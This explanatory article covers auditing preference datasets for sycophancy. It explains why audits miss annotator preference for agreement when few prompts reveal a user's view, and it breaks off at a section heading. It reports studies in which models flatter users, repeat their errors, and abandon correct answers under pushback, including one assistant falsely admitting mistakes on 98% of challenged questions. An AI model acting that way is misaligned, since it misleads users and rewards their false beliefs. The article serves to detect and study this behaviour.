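# How preference datasets with few opinionated user prompts can hide a sycophancy risk

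## Preference data, sycophancy and what an audit checks

Developers usually train a chat assistant in stages. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing (pre-training), then to imitate good answers to sample requests (supervised fine-tuning), and finally learns from comparisons between answers. These comparisons form a preference dataset, which contains prompts, each with two or more answers and a judgement of which is better. Researchers have often traced sycophancy to this last stage. A sycophantic assistant agrees with users or affirms them when the facts or the situation call for correction, qualification or resistance.

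Developers can inspect a preference dataset for sycophancy before training on it, but they can miss the problem if few of the prompts reveal the user's opinion. An answer can't agree with an opinion the user hasn't expressed, so a dataset of mostly neutral requests will look free of sycophancy even if its annotators would have favored answers that agreed with the user.

### A preference pair and its uses

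The smallest unit of such a dataset is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Here is an invented one:

| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest? |
| Chosen response | At about 70 °C. The air pressure there is roughly a third of the pressure at sea level, and water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops. |
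| Rejected response | At 100 °C, which is the boiling point of water. |

Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an answer labelled "chosen" only has to beat the alternatives shown, and every answer in the comparison may be wrong. The judge can be a paid annotator, a user who votes between two answers to their own question, or another language model. Sometimes nobody compares the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, made 125,000 of its preference pairs this way. They used a model with 32 billion parameters to write every chosen response and one with 0.6 billion to write every rejected response, presuming that the larger model answers better.

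One way to use the pairs is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The most common type, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the Bradley-Terry model. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the judgements in the dataset as probable as possible. The assistant then writes new responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The process therefore uses two sets of prompts, one in the preference dataset and one in reinforcement learning. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) note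 in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that the outcome depends on the reinforcement learning prompts as well as on the reward model.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training with a reference model, normally a frozen copy from the start of the stage. The score of a response y, which Blank and colleagues call DPO's implicit reward, is

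r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the update. A response that has become twice as likely since training began thus scores β times 0.69. DPO puts these scores into the same logistic formula and pushes the chosen response up relative to the rejected one.

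Both methods learn from the difference between two responses to the same prompt. If both responses agree with the user, or neither does, the preference between them gives no direct information about whether agreement is better.

### Which agreement counts

Researchers do not use the word "sycophancy" consistently. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) mentions a preprint in which Lim and Lee used "sycophancy" in August 2024 and "agreeableness bias" by October. The most useful definition for an audit comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026). In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they treat sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the assistant validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

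The qualifier "inappropriate" matters because users are often right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines agreement as y = c, where c is the user's claim and y is the model's answer. The agreement is genuine if c matches the true answer, y*, and sycophantic if it doesn't. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, the answer "yes, 5" is sycophantic, but if the user believes that it is 6, "yes, 6" is correct, even though the wording may be otherwise the same. An auditor who counted every "yes" as a fault would wrongly flag annotators for picking correct answers for well-informed users, and a developer who acted on that finding might train an assistant to contradict people who are right.

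The formula works only where there is a true answer to check against. But an assistant can also be sycophantic about questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether a poem is good or whether a user behaved well in a quarrel. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) therefore drops the requirement of factual error. Under its definition, an assistant can be sycophantic by giving praise without grounds or by proceeding as if a doubtful premise were true. Warmth, politeness and empathy alone do not count, nor does changing an answer in response to new evidence. This wider definition fits ordinary conversation better but is harder to apply, since two careful people may disagree about how much criticism a poem deserved.

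### What the user gives away

A response can agree with a user only if the input reveals something to agree with. A user cue is anything in the input that shows what the user believes, who the user is, or what the user wrongly takes for granted, and an opinionated prompt is a prompt with at least one such cue. The main kinds, with an invented prompt for each, are these:

| User cue | Invented prompt | A sycophantic response would |
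|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | "I think homework is useless for children under ten. What does the research say?" | pick out only the findings that suit the opinion |
| Stated identity | "I'm a retired naval officer. Should the country spend more on its fleet?" | recommend more ships because a naval officer is asking |
| Mistaken premise | "How many days of antibiotics do I need to get rid of a cold?" | name a number of days, though antibiotics do not work on colds |
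| Judgement of the user's own work | "I wrote this cover letter last night and I'm really pleased with it. Is it good?" | praise a weak letter |
| Pushback against an earlier answer | "No, that's wrong. Check again." (after a correct answer) | apologise and give a different answer |

The antibiotics prompt contains no phrase such as "I think", which makes a cue of this kind easy to overlook.

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from 2023 with most of these kinds of cues. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it, and colder feedback when the user disliked it. When users attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants frequently repeated the error, although each could name the right poet if asked. One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly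 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions after a user challenged its answer. Perez and colleagues had already tested stated identities in 2022, using multiple-choice questions in which users introduce themselves. They found that models lean towards the views such a person would hold.

These assistants are long out of date, but small changes in a cue still make a large difference. Blank and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 by disputing its correct answers and forcing a one-letter reply. The model gave up the correct answer in 33% of cases when the user only disputed it, and in 94.5% when the user also named a wrong option. A dataset that contains one form of pushback may therefore be a poor guide to how annotators or models treat another.

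### Audits and false negatives

Auditing preference data means examining the pairs before training for signs that the judgements favour a behaviour the developer does not want. This costs less than training a model and discovering the behaviour afterwards, and it can catch problems that the annotation instructions didn't cover. Lambert counts sycophancy among the biases that reflect human weaknesses and often fall outside the criteria anyone would think to give annotators.

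Audits of preference data have used different methods. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a check in which a language model labelled the chosen and rejected responses in OLMo 3's DPO data as sycophantic or not. It flagged less than 1% of the data, and more rejected responses than chosen ones. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and then fitted a statistical model to find out which features predicted the human choice. Here, "audit" means an examination of the data. Some papers use the word for tests of a finished model, such as the search in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) for the questions on which a model gives way most under pressure.

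A sycophancy audit produces a false negative when it finds no problem in a dataset whose annotators, or whatever procedure replaced them, do favour inappropriate agreement. The auditor concludes that this preference is absent, even though the dataset's pairs could not have revealed it.

Suppose a second user asks the Everest question but adds a wrong answer: "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest? I'm fairly sure it's 100 °C, the same as anywhere else." The two responses can stay exactly the same. With the neutral prompt, an annotator who picks "100 °C" over "about 70 °C" has made a mistake in physics, but the choice can't show whether annotators reward agreement, because the user expressed no belief. With the opinionated prompt it can, because "100 °C" is now also the answer that agrees with the user.

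The neutral version is useful as a baseline because some annotators will pick 100 °C out of ignorance, whatever the user says. If 5 in 100 do so with the neutral prompt and 30 in 100 with the opinionated one (the numbers are invented), the user's remark accounts for the difference of 25 in 100. If the dataset instead contained ten thousand neutral questions and no opinionated ones, an auditor would see annotators who are right 95% of the time and could not detect that a user's remark would sway another 25 in 100.

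The strength of the effect will also depend on who judges the responses. A user who votes on answers to their own question is deciding whether to reward agreement with themselves, while a hired annotator reading a stranger's conversation has less at stake. Lambert, crediting John Schulman, says sycophancy makes it an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses.

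### Two separate claims

The worry about missing opinionated prompts contains two claims, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other. The audit claim is about measurement. It says that a shortage of such prompts hides sycophancy from anyone inspecting the dataset, which could be true even if nobody ever trained on it. The training claim is the causal claim that the shortage lets the trained model become or stay sycophantic when a fuller dataset would have prevented it.

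An audit can miss annotators' preference for agreement when few prompts in a dataset state an opinion, but this doesn't imply that training on the dataset makes a model sycophantic. That claim is actually harder to defend if annotators never had the chance to reward agreement, because the labels then don't record their preference for it and a model can hardly learn it from them. The danger would come in the next batch, when a developer reassured by the clean audit gives the same annotators many opinionated prompts.

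So the training claim needs another explanation of how the missing prompts lead to sycophancy. The simplest is that the model is already sycophantic before preference training, and nothing in the preference data corrects it. This explanation has some support, since *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) both find that much of the sycophancy is present before preference training begins. But the same finding also weakens the training claim, because it places the main cause in earlier stages, whose effects a better preference dataset may or may not be able to undo.

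Sycophancy can also arise through overgeneralization. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues, in Blank and colleagues' summary, that a reward model can learn the general rule that agreement is good when annotators prefer responses matching the user's stance, and that further training then amplifies the rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this could happen even when annotators choose well. If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, annotators have good reason to prefer agreement, but the model may still learn to associate agreement with reward. This requires some opinionated prompts, but the dataset would lack those in which the user is wrong and the better response corrects them.

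A clean audit followed by a sycophantic model does not prove the training claim, because the sycophancy may have another cause. OLMo 3 is an example. Blank and colleagues found that its sycophancy more than doubled after DPO, but they attribute the rise to differences between the models that wrote the responses, not to the choice of prompts. A proper test of the training claim would train one model with the opinionated prompts and one without them, keep the source of the responses fixed, and compare the two models. The audit claim can be tested without training a model. The same annotators would judge the same responses under neutral and opinionated versions of a prompt, which would show whether an audit of the neutral half alone would have missed the difference.

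## Why an audit can find no sycophancy when few users state a view

Auditors of preference data usually identify which properties of a response make annotators more likely to choose it, then check whether agreement with the user is one of them. The effect of prompts that give no sign of the user's view on the result depends on how the auditor defines and measures those properties.

### Scoring a fixed list of properties

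The pairs that Sharma and colleagues audited came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers chose between two responses from an assistant. On each of the 23 features, GPT-4 recorded +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if response B did, and 0 if the two were similar. The statistical model was a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

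Here φ is a feature's recorded score and α is that feature's weight when the others are equal. The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

No single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about 6%, but matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences had one of the largest effects. This remained true when Sharma and colleagues left out a sixth of the data, in six different ways, and when they left other features out of the regression, although authoritativeness sometimes had a larger effect. Annotators also favored truthful responses. An audit of ordinary preference data can therefore find annotators rewarding agreement, as this one did, even when nobody designed the dataset to test for it.

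For a prompt without a user cue, GPT-4 should record a 0 for agreement, so the agreement term drops out of the formula for that pair. The pair can still help to estimate the weight of truthfulness or politeness, but it doesn't affect the weight of agreement. This is an advantage over a simple average, which would count every neutral prompt as a case of no sycophancy.

The published figure is still hard to interpret because it combines two questions: which response agreed better with beliefs the user had stated, and which agreed better with beliefs the user had implied. Sharma and colleagues merged them because the two estimates were correlated and therefore unreliable on their own. But almost any request implies some preference. If someone asks for a vegan recipe, a response without meat "matches the user's preferences" simply by doing what they asked. The combined feature therefore includes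 ordinary helpfulness and justified agreement along with sycophancy, and the paper doesn't report how many prompts state a view.

### Deriving the properties from the responses

A fixed list can only turn up what its author thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, instead derived the features from the data with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that learns to describe each input with a few items from a longer list. If the input is a vector x, the network approximates it as

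x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

The vectors d are the features, which are the same for every input, while the weights z change from input to input and are mostly zero. Training adjusts the features until a handful of them can reconstruct each input fairly well. Because the network can use only a few features at a time, each one tends to represent a recurring pattern that a person can name.

Movva and colleagues represented the meaning of each response as an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's in each pair. They trained a separate autoencoder on these differences for each of seven datasets, with 32 features, of which about four were active in a typical pair. A language model named each feature after comparing five pairs in which the feature was strong. The researchers kept a name only if a second model, applying it to 300 other pairs,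 largely reproduced the feature's values. They then used logistic regression to find which features predicted the annotators' choices between responses of equal length.

The procedure separates a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which response annotators chose. An audit can easily confuse the two. If the responses in every pair are equally formal, nobody can learn from the dataset whether annotators like formality.

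Whether a response agrees with the user, however, depends on both the response and the prompt, and the autoencoder receives only the responses. In the previous section's example, the question is about the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, and the two answers are "about 70 °C" and "100 °C". The difference between their embeddings is the same whether or not the user has said that the answer is 100 °C, so the autoencoder assigns the pair the same features in both cases. If the user's remark changes which answer annotators pick, the regression averages the two cases.

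Movva and colleagues tried adding the prompt's embedding, but it did not consistently improve the prediction of choices. They suggest this is because responses often repeat the important details of a prompt, as when an answer begins by mentioning the user's budget for a trip to Rome. They leave other ways of using the prompt to future work. Their explanation is plausible for budgets but less convincing for an answer that accepts a false premise without mentioning it. Average accuracy would also barely change if the embedding helped only with a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the data.

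Across the seven datasets they list 160 features with reliable names, and none of the names mentions agreement with the user. These come closest:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | optimistic framing that omits social and systemic critique | +12% | 10% |
| HH-RLHF | substantive advice, not brief enthusiastic affirmation | +6% | 23% |
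| PRISM | an unequivocal yes | +3% | 13% |
| Reddit | a direct answer that doesn't redirect, defer or challenge the premise | +1% | 19% |
| HH-RLHF | affirmation or good wishes | 0% | 11% |

In a separate comparison, a language model judged which response took the more critical stance in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. The more critical response did better on Reddit, where the preferred response is the comment with more upvotes, and worse in Community Alignment, where annotators hold conversations about values. Movva and colleagues call the critical stance an anti-sycophantic feature, which is only roughly right because a critical answer can flatter a user who already takes a gloomy view.

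Both audits covered HH-RLHF. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors of preference in it, but the 24 named features that Movva and colleagues list for it include nothing similar. The two teams' data were not identical. Movva and colleagues did not use only the helpfulness part, and they filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, which probably removed some of the prompts where a mistaken premise is easiest to check.

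The learned features also explain this dataset poorly. Their AUC, a measure of prediction where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, is 0.587 on HH-RLHF, compared with 0.789 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same choices. That is 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts. The 32 features must miss much of what influenced the HH-RLHF annotators. That could include a preference for agreement, which someone who had read only this audit would have no reason to suspect.

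### Reading the prompt and the response together

In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire audited 259,842 preference pairs from Dolci, the dataset behind OLMo 3, using the prompts as well as the responses. They ran the text through Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning and applied a sparse autoencoder to its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Because the model processes the response after the prompt, its activations on "100 °C" can depend on what the user said earlier. A feature for agreeing with the user is therefore possible.

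They analysed the pairs in two ways. One analysis grouped pairs by the content of their responses and measured which features appeared more often in chosen than in rejected responses. The other grouped pairs by the features active in the prompt, and computed for each group of prompts and each group of response features

Δ = (mean chosen-minus-rejected difference inside the group) − (the same mean outside it)

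A large Δ suggests that training will teach the model something specific to that kind of prompt. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. The analysis by response content explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9), and the analysis by prompt explained 58%. They had expected the second figure to be lower because a prompt group often contained only about 0.1% of the data (some 260 pairs).

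Only the less accurate analysis found sycophancy. It identified a group of physics prompts in which the preferred responses were sycophantic. After DPO, the model was more likely to adopt the framing of a speculative physics prompt than to correct it, and a GPT-5.5 judge gave it higher scores for praising the user than before. Bhalla and colleagues note that a purely global analysis can obscure patterns this rare.

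The audit found little other clearly sycophantic data in Dolci, even with a probe, a simple classifier that detects sycophancy from a model's activations. The model already scored high on general sycophancy tests before DPO, and DPO changed the result only slightly. Blank and colleagues measured a much larger rise in OLMo 3 itself, so the outcome may depend on the model and the test. The shortage of sycophantic pairs could mean that Dolci's labelling procedure doesn't favour agreement, or that few of its prompts contained anything for a response to agree with. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't count the prompts with user cues.

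Grouping by prompt can also miss questions with mistaken premises. The groups that Bhalla and colleagues describe mostly follow subject matter, such as physics questions or requests for taboo fiction. Mistaken premises occur in questions on every subject, including cooking, law and medicine, so they may never form a group of their own. An auditor browsing the groups would then miss them, even when the pairs are in the dataset.

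### How averaging shrinks a gap

An auditor who labels every response can compute an agreement gap, here the share of chosen responses that agree with the user minus the share of rejected responses that do. The gap for a whole dataset is the sum, over its slices, of each slice's share of the pairs times its own gap:

G = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + s_k g_k

If 2% of the pairs have an opinionated prompt and a gap of 0.30, and the gap is zero everywhere else, then G = 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the 200 opinionated ones might divide up like this (the numbers are invented):

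| Which response agrees with the user | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the chosen response | 80 |
| Only the rejected response | 20 |
| Both | 40 |
| Neither | 60 |

Chosen responses agree with the user in 120 of the 200 pairs and rejected responses in 60, which gives the gap of 0.30. Where exactly one response agreed, annotators picked it four times out of five. But across all 10,000 pairs, this strong preference produces only 60 more agreeing responses among the chosen than among the rejected, so an auditor would probably report that both agree with users equally often.

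Small labelling errors in the other 98% can reverse the sign of G. Suppose a labelling model mislabels politeness as agreement slightly more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones, giving the neutral prompts a gap of −0.01. They then contribute −0.0098 to the total, and G falls to −0.0038. The previous section's check of OLMo 3's data flagged more rejected responses than chosen ones. That result is therefore compatible with a positive gap among opinionated prompts, though it is not evidence of one.

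Dilution affects some methods more than others. It hardly biases the regression by Sharma and colleagues, in which neutral prompts do not shift the weight for agreement. A sparse autoencoder can also pick up something rare if the responses differ in a distinctive way. In PRISM, Movva and colleagues found that a lack of substance about Israel and Palestine lowered a response's win rate by 18%, though this feature occurred in just 2% of pairs. But with only 32 features per dataset, their autoencoder may capture common patterns such as length and formatting instead of rare ones. They also left out any feature that occurred in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs when they compared datasets.

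An auditor who has labelled the prompts can fix this by reporting g for each slice, which needs no new data. The weight given to the slice where users state a view should depend on how often real users write such prompts.

### Pairs that offer no choice

Half of the 200 opinionated pairs in the table contribute nothing to the gap, because both responses agree with the user or neither does. Only mixed pairs, in which exactly one response agrees, are informative. If m is the share of mixed pairs in a slice and w is the share of them that the agreeing response wins, the gap is

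g = mw − m(1 − w) = m(2w − 1)

In the table, m is 0.5 and w is 0.8, so g is 0.30. A gap of zero is ambiguous because annotators may be indifferent to agreement (w = 0.5), or they may never have had a choice about it (m = 0). An auditor should therefore report m and w separately.

A slice can be full of opinionated prompts and still have few mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other doesn't. Suppose a developer samples both responses from the same model, and each independently agrees with a mistaken user with probability a. The share of mixed pairs is then 2a(1 − a), which is 50% if the model agrees half the time but only 9.5% if it agrees 95% of the time. A more reliably sycophantic model therefore gives the developer less evidence about whether annotators favor agreement. Drawing the two responses from different models may help, but the responses may then also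 differ in length, fluency and accuracy, and an annotator might pick the agreeing one for any of those reasons.

This problem concerns measurable preferences, meaning what a dataset could show, which can be considered before anyone looks at the labels. Movva and colleagues compare two datasets whose annotators were both told to hold conversations about values. PRISM's developers sampled responses independently from 21 models, and the responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's developers asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in what they recommended. A developer can compare responses in this way before paying for any judgements, and generate new ones if they lack the variation it wants to study. Bhalla and colleagues apply a similar principle in their analysis by response content, counting a feature as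 zero if it is active enough in both responses.

The measurable preferences that Movva and colleagues compute describe how responses differ, not how varied the prompts are. They divide the creation of a preference dataset into three distributions: prompts, responses given the prompt, and labels given both. A lack of mixed pairs is a fault in the distribution of responses, so checking for it may not reveal a lack of opinionated prompts, which is a fault in the distribution of prompts. For example, a dataset could contain thousands of pairs with one encouraging and one critical response, and so measure a preference for encouragement, without containing any prompt in which the user is wrong. To apply the idea to sycophancy, an auditor would first have to select the opinionated prompts and then check whether the responses to those prompts differ in agreement.

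Sharma and colleagues avoided both faults in a separate experiment by writing the prompts and the responses themselves. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Each prompt had one response that agreed with the user and one that corrected them, so every pair was mixed. The preference model used in training Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

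These percentages don't estimate how often annotators reward false agreement in ordinary data. Sharma and colleagues made the agreeing responses unusually persuasive by generating 4,096 candidates for each misconception and keeping the one that a preference model scored highest. The 95% is also partly due to comparing those responses with corrections that gave no reasons. The experiment does show that a system can have a strong preference for agreement on prompts like these even when its training data as a whole also rewards truthfulness.

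### Too few pairs to tell

Even an auditor who isolates the right slice and counts only the mixed pairs may have too few of them. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and 1% of the prompts contain a mistaken premise. If 40% of those 100 pairs are mixed, and the agreeing response wins 60% of the mixed pairs, it wins 24 out of 40.

The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion, is

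(w + z²/2n ± z√(w(1 − w)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If annotators favour the agreeing response in 24 of 40 mixed pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 45% to about 74%. The data are therefore compatible with either a slight preference against agreement or a strong preference for it. Annotators with no preference would favour the agreeing response in at least 24 of 40 pairs about 13% of the time, so an auditor who requires statistical significance would report no finding. Even if the true rate were 60%, only about one in five samples of 40 mixed pairs would give an interval entirely above 50%, so most audits of this size would miss the preference.

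Safeguards against false alarms make an effect in a small slice of the data even harder to detect. An auditor who tests many features will find some that seem to matter by luck, so Movva and colleagues require stronger evidence for each feature when they test more of them. For the 24 features of HH-RLHF, the p-value threshold is about 0.002. In a simple two-sided test on 40 mixed pairs, the agreeing response would have to win at least 31 times to meet it. Bhalla and colleagues discard any effect in their analysis by response content that changes direction between two random halves of the data. If the agreeing response had a true win rate of 60% and each half contained 20 mixed pairs, it would win a majority in both halves only about 57% of the time.

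The regression by Sharma and colleagues has a different safeguard: a Laplace prior with a scale of 0.01, which assumes before any data come in that all the weights are close to zero. In a simplified version with agreement as the only feature, n mixed pairs and a win rate of w give the log-likelihood a slope of n(w − 0.5) at a weight of zero. The log-prior falls away on either side of zero with a slope of 1/0.01 = 100, so the most probable weight stays at exactly zero unless n × |w − 0.5| is greater than 100. The 40 mixed pairs in the example give 40 × 0.1 = 4. At a win rate of 60%, it would take more than 1,000 mixed pairs to move the estimate from zero.

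HH-RLHF evidently had enough informative pairs to overcome the prior, so the prior does not undermine the published result. But the same method could return a weight of almost zero for a dataset with few opinionated prompts, even if its annotators strongly favoured agreement. Sharma and colleagues chose the scale of the prior to maximise accuracy on held-out choices. That criterion is reasonable for explaining a dataset in general, but rare prompts have little effect on it.

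Collecting more pairs narrows the interval, and the number required depends on the effect the auditor wants to detect. A benchmark of 50% is right for testing whether annotators favour agreement on balance, but it is too high when the user's premise is false, because the agreeing answer is then wrong and careful annotators should choose it much less than half the time. In the example, false agreement wins about 45% of the mixed pairs even at the lower end of the interval. If annotators choose the same wrong answers only 5% of the time under neutral versions of the prompts, 40 pairs are already enough to show a serious problem that a test against 50% would miss.

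## Labelling prompts for user views, identities and mistaken premises

An auditor has to find the opinionated prompts before reporting their agreement gap separately. Dolci alone has about 260,000 pairs, too many for anyone to read, so the auditor needs an automatic labeller and a sample of human labels to test it against. The auditor also needs written labelling rules, since careful readers can disagree about whether a prompt reveals a view.

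### Searching for keywords

The simplest way to label prompts is to search them for a list of words. Blank and colleagues did this to look for pushback in Dolci and find out whether its pairs contained direct examples of an assistant giving way to a user. They searched its 10,000 multi-turn conversations for terms such as "no", "wrong", "again" and "should be" and got 2,453 hits. Samples contained many false positives, with "no" appearing in stories, "again" in song titles and "should be" in formatting instructions. They then kept only the messages that addressed the model directly ("you misunderstood") or used a corrective phrase ("that's not what I asked"), which left 257. A language model classified only 11 of these as concerning a matter of fact. In those 11, users were typically asking the assistant to update facts it had missed, and the two responses differed in quality, not in how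 far they gave way to the user.

Fewer than 1 in 200 of the original hits were therefore genuine. The search may also have missed cases. "Are you sure?", one of the challenges Blank and colleagues use to test models, contains none of the four search terms above, and they do not report checking the 7,547 conversations without a hit.

Mistaken premises are even harder to find with a word list. "How many days of antibiotics do I need to get rid of a cold?" uses the same vocabulary as a sensible question about antibiotics for pneumonia, and telling them apart takes medical knowledge. A word list can help an auditor collect examples while drafting the labelling rules, but the number of matches is a poor estimate of how many opinionated prompts a dataset contains.

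### Two schemes that use a judge model

The alternative is to have a language model read each prompt. Blank and colleagues did this for the whole of Dolci with Anthropic's Sonnet 5, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did it for samples of three other datasets, mainly with Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The two teams made different choices:

| | Blank and colleagues | Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
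|---|---|---|
| Unit | one stance per prompt | each claim the user makes |
| Truth of the user's view | true, false or unverifiable | seven validity labels |
| Other labels | none | content area, openness to disagreement, harm from wrongly agreeing and from wrongly objecting |
| Scale for responses | five points, from contradiction (0) to explicit affirmation (1) | seven types, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6) |
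| Test against human labels | none reported | 398 examples |

Blank and colleagues' judge received the user's last message and both final responses in random order, with no label showing which response was chosen. If it found no stance, both responses automatically scored 0.5. To identify mixed pairs, the researchers counted scores of at least 0.75 as agreement and scores of at most 0.25 as disagreement.

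The judge labelled the prompt and the responses in a single step, which could make it miss mistaken premises more often when both responses accept them. Without a correction to draw its attention to the mistake, the judge may record that the user has no stance. An auditor can avoid this by having the judge label the prompt before it sees any response.

### How much of the conversation to read

A judge that reads only the last message has less text to process, but it often can't tell what the user is talking about. If the message is "No, that's wrong. Check again.", the judge can tell that the user disagrees but not whether the user is right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the source of Blank and colleagues' definition of a stance, allows for a stance that builds up over several turns and counts the earlier messages that reveal it as part of the input. Reading only the last message probably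 did little harm in Dolci, where only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, but it would do more harm in a dataset of long conversations.

Identity cues are another reason to read earlier messages in the conversation. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six ways of conveying a user's identity to a model and describes traces in the conversation history as the most realistic, because they are present whenever a prompt is not the first message.

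The drawback of labelling whole conversations is that long ones contain much that is irrelevant to the current question. If a user mentioned being vegetarian ten messages ago and now asks how to sort a list in Python, the earlier remark gives the response nothing to agree with. A workable rule is to show the labeller the whole conversation, count a cue only if it is relevant to the current request, and have the labeller record which turn it appears in. The auditor can then use the same labels to report one count for the last turn and another for the full conversation.

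### Which cues to count

Both schemes include implied views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives the example of a user who asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change, a question that reveals a belief without stating it. Labels that left out implied views would miss most mistaken premises. But implied views are more subjective to label, so it helps to record them separately from stated ones.

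Blank and colleagues told their judge to ignore opinions in any text the user merely quotes, pastes or wants translated, summarised, rewritten or debugged. Otherwise, every request to summarise an editorial would count as an opinionated prompt. But the rule also excludes people's own writing, and someone who pastes in their own essay on the dangers of vaccines and asks for smoother transitions probably believes what it says.

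Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply their exemption to the response instead, on the grounds that a model writing on the user's behalf, or in a fictional character's voice, is not endorsing the content. But they also want their grader to catch a response that drafts a document exaggerating the user's qualifications, and it is hard to see how both rules could apply to the same cover letter. A separate label for views in supplied text would let an auditor count such prompts without first deciding which rule applies.

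Neither scheme has a label for identity. Blank and colleagues define a stance as a position, belief or sentiment about a claim or topic. The retired naval officer who asks whether the country should spend more on its fleet states no stance, so the judge would probably treat the prompt as neutral. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader might record the officer's career as a claim about personal circumstances, the same category as "My boss yelled at me today". The prompt would then count, but its label wouldn't distinguish it as an identity cue. Their method also counts many factual remarks about a user's life that no response is likely to flatter. The two schemes' totals are therefore not comparable, and an auditor interested in identities has to ask the labeller about them directly.

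### Judging whether the user is right

Blank and colleagues sort stances into true, false and unverifiable, but their published results place only about 60% of the prompts with a stance in one of these categories and do not explain the rest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues divide claims more finely. All the examples below are theirs except the one about lying, which is invented:

| Validity label | Meaning | Example |
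|---|---|---|
| Valid | accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| Partially valid | contains truth but omits an important qualification | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | evidence refutes it | The Great Wall of China is visible from space |
| Unsupported | evidence could support it but does not | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | evidence on both sides, and experts disagree | Remote work is more productive |
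| Religious or value-based | rests on faith or values, not evidence | Lying is wrong even when it is kind |
| Unverifiable | a personal experience that outsiders cannot check | My boss yelled at me today |

An unverifiable claim also gets a second label, which is "grounded" unless the claim itself has features that would worry a mental health professional, such as a belief that large groups are coordinating against the user.

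The extra categories are useful because they separate prompts that need different responses. With only three labels, a judge might label both the remark about remote work and the one about the boss unverifiable. Sympathy alone is a reasonable reply to an employee whose boss yelled at them, but simply agreeing with the remark about remote work would hide a real dispute.

The five content areas are facts, moral and interpersonal questions, the user's beliefs about themselves, the user's actions and work, and the nature of the AI itself. Openness is low if the user wants validation or treats the matter as settled, and high if the user invites criticism. Openness is worth labelling in an audit because it is closely related to how models behave. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on prompts written to elicit agreement, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% at low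 openness and 14.0% at high openness. A dataset with many mistaken premises could still lack the difficult ones if nearly all of those premises came from users who had asked for correction.

When an auditor labels every claim separately, errors can add up in the summary label for the whole prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the composition of their datasets by the worst validity label among each example's claims. Under this rule, if a labeller wrongly calls 3% of sound claims invalid and its errors are independent, a prompt with three sound claims has an 8.7% chance of being labelled "invalid".

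### What the validation tested

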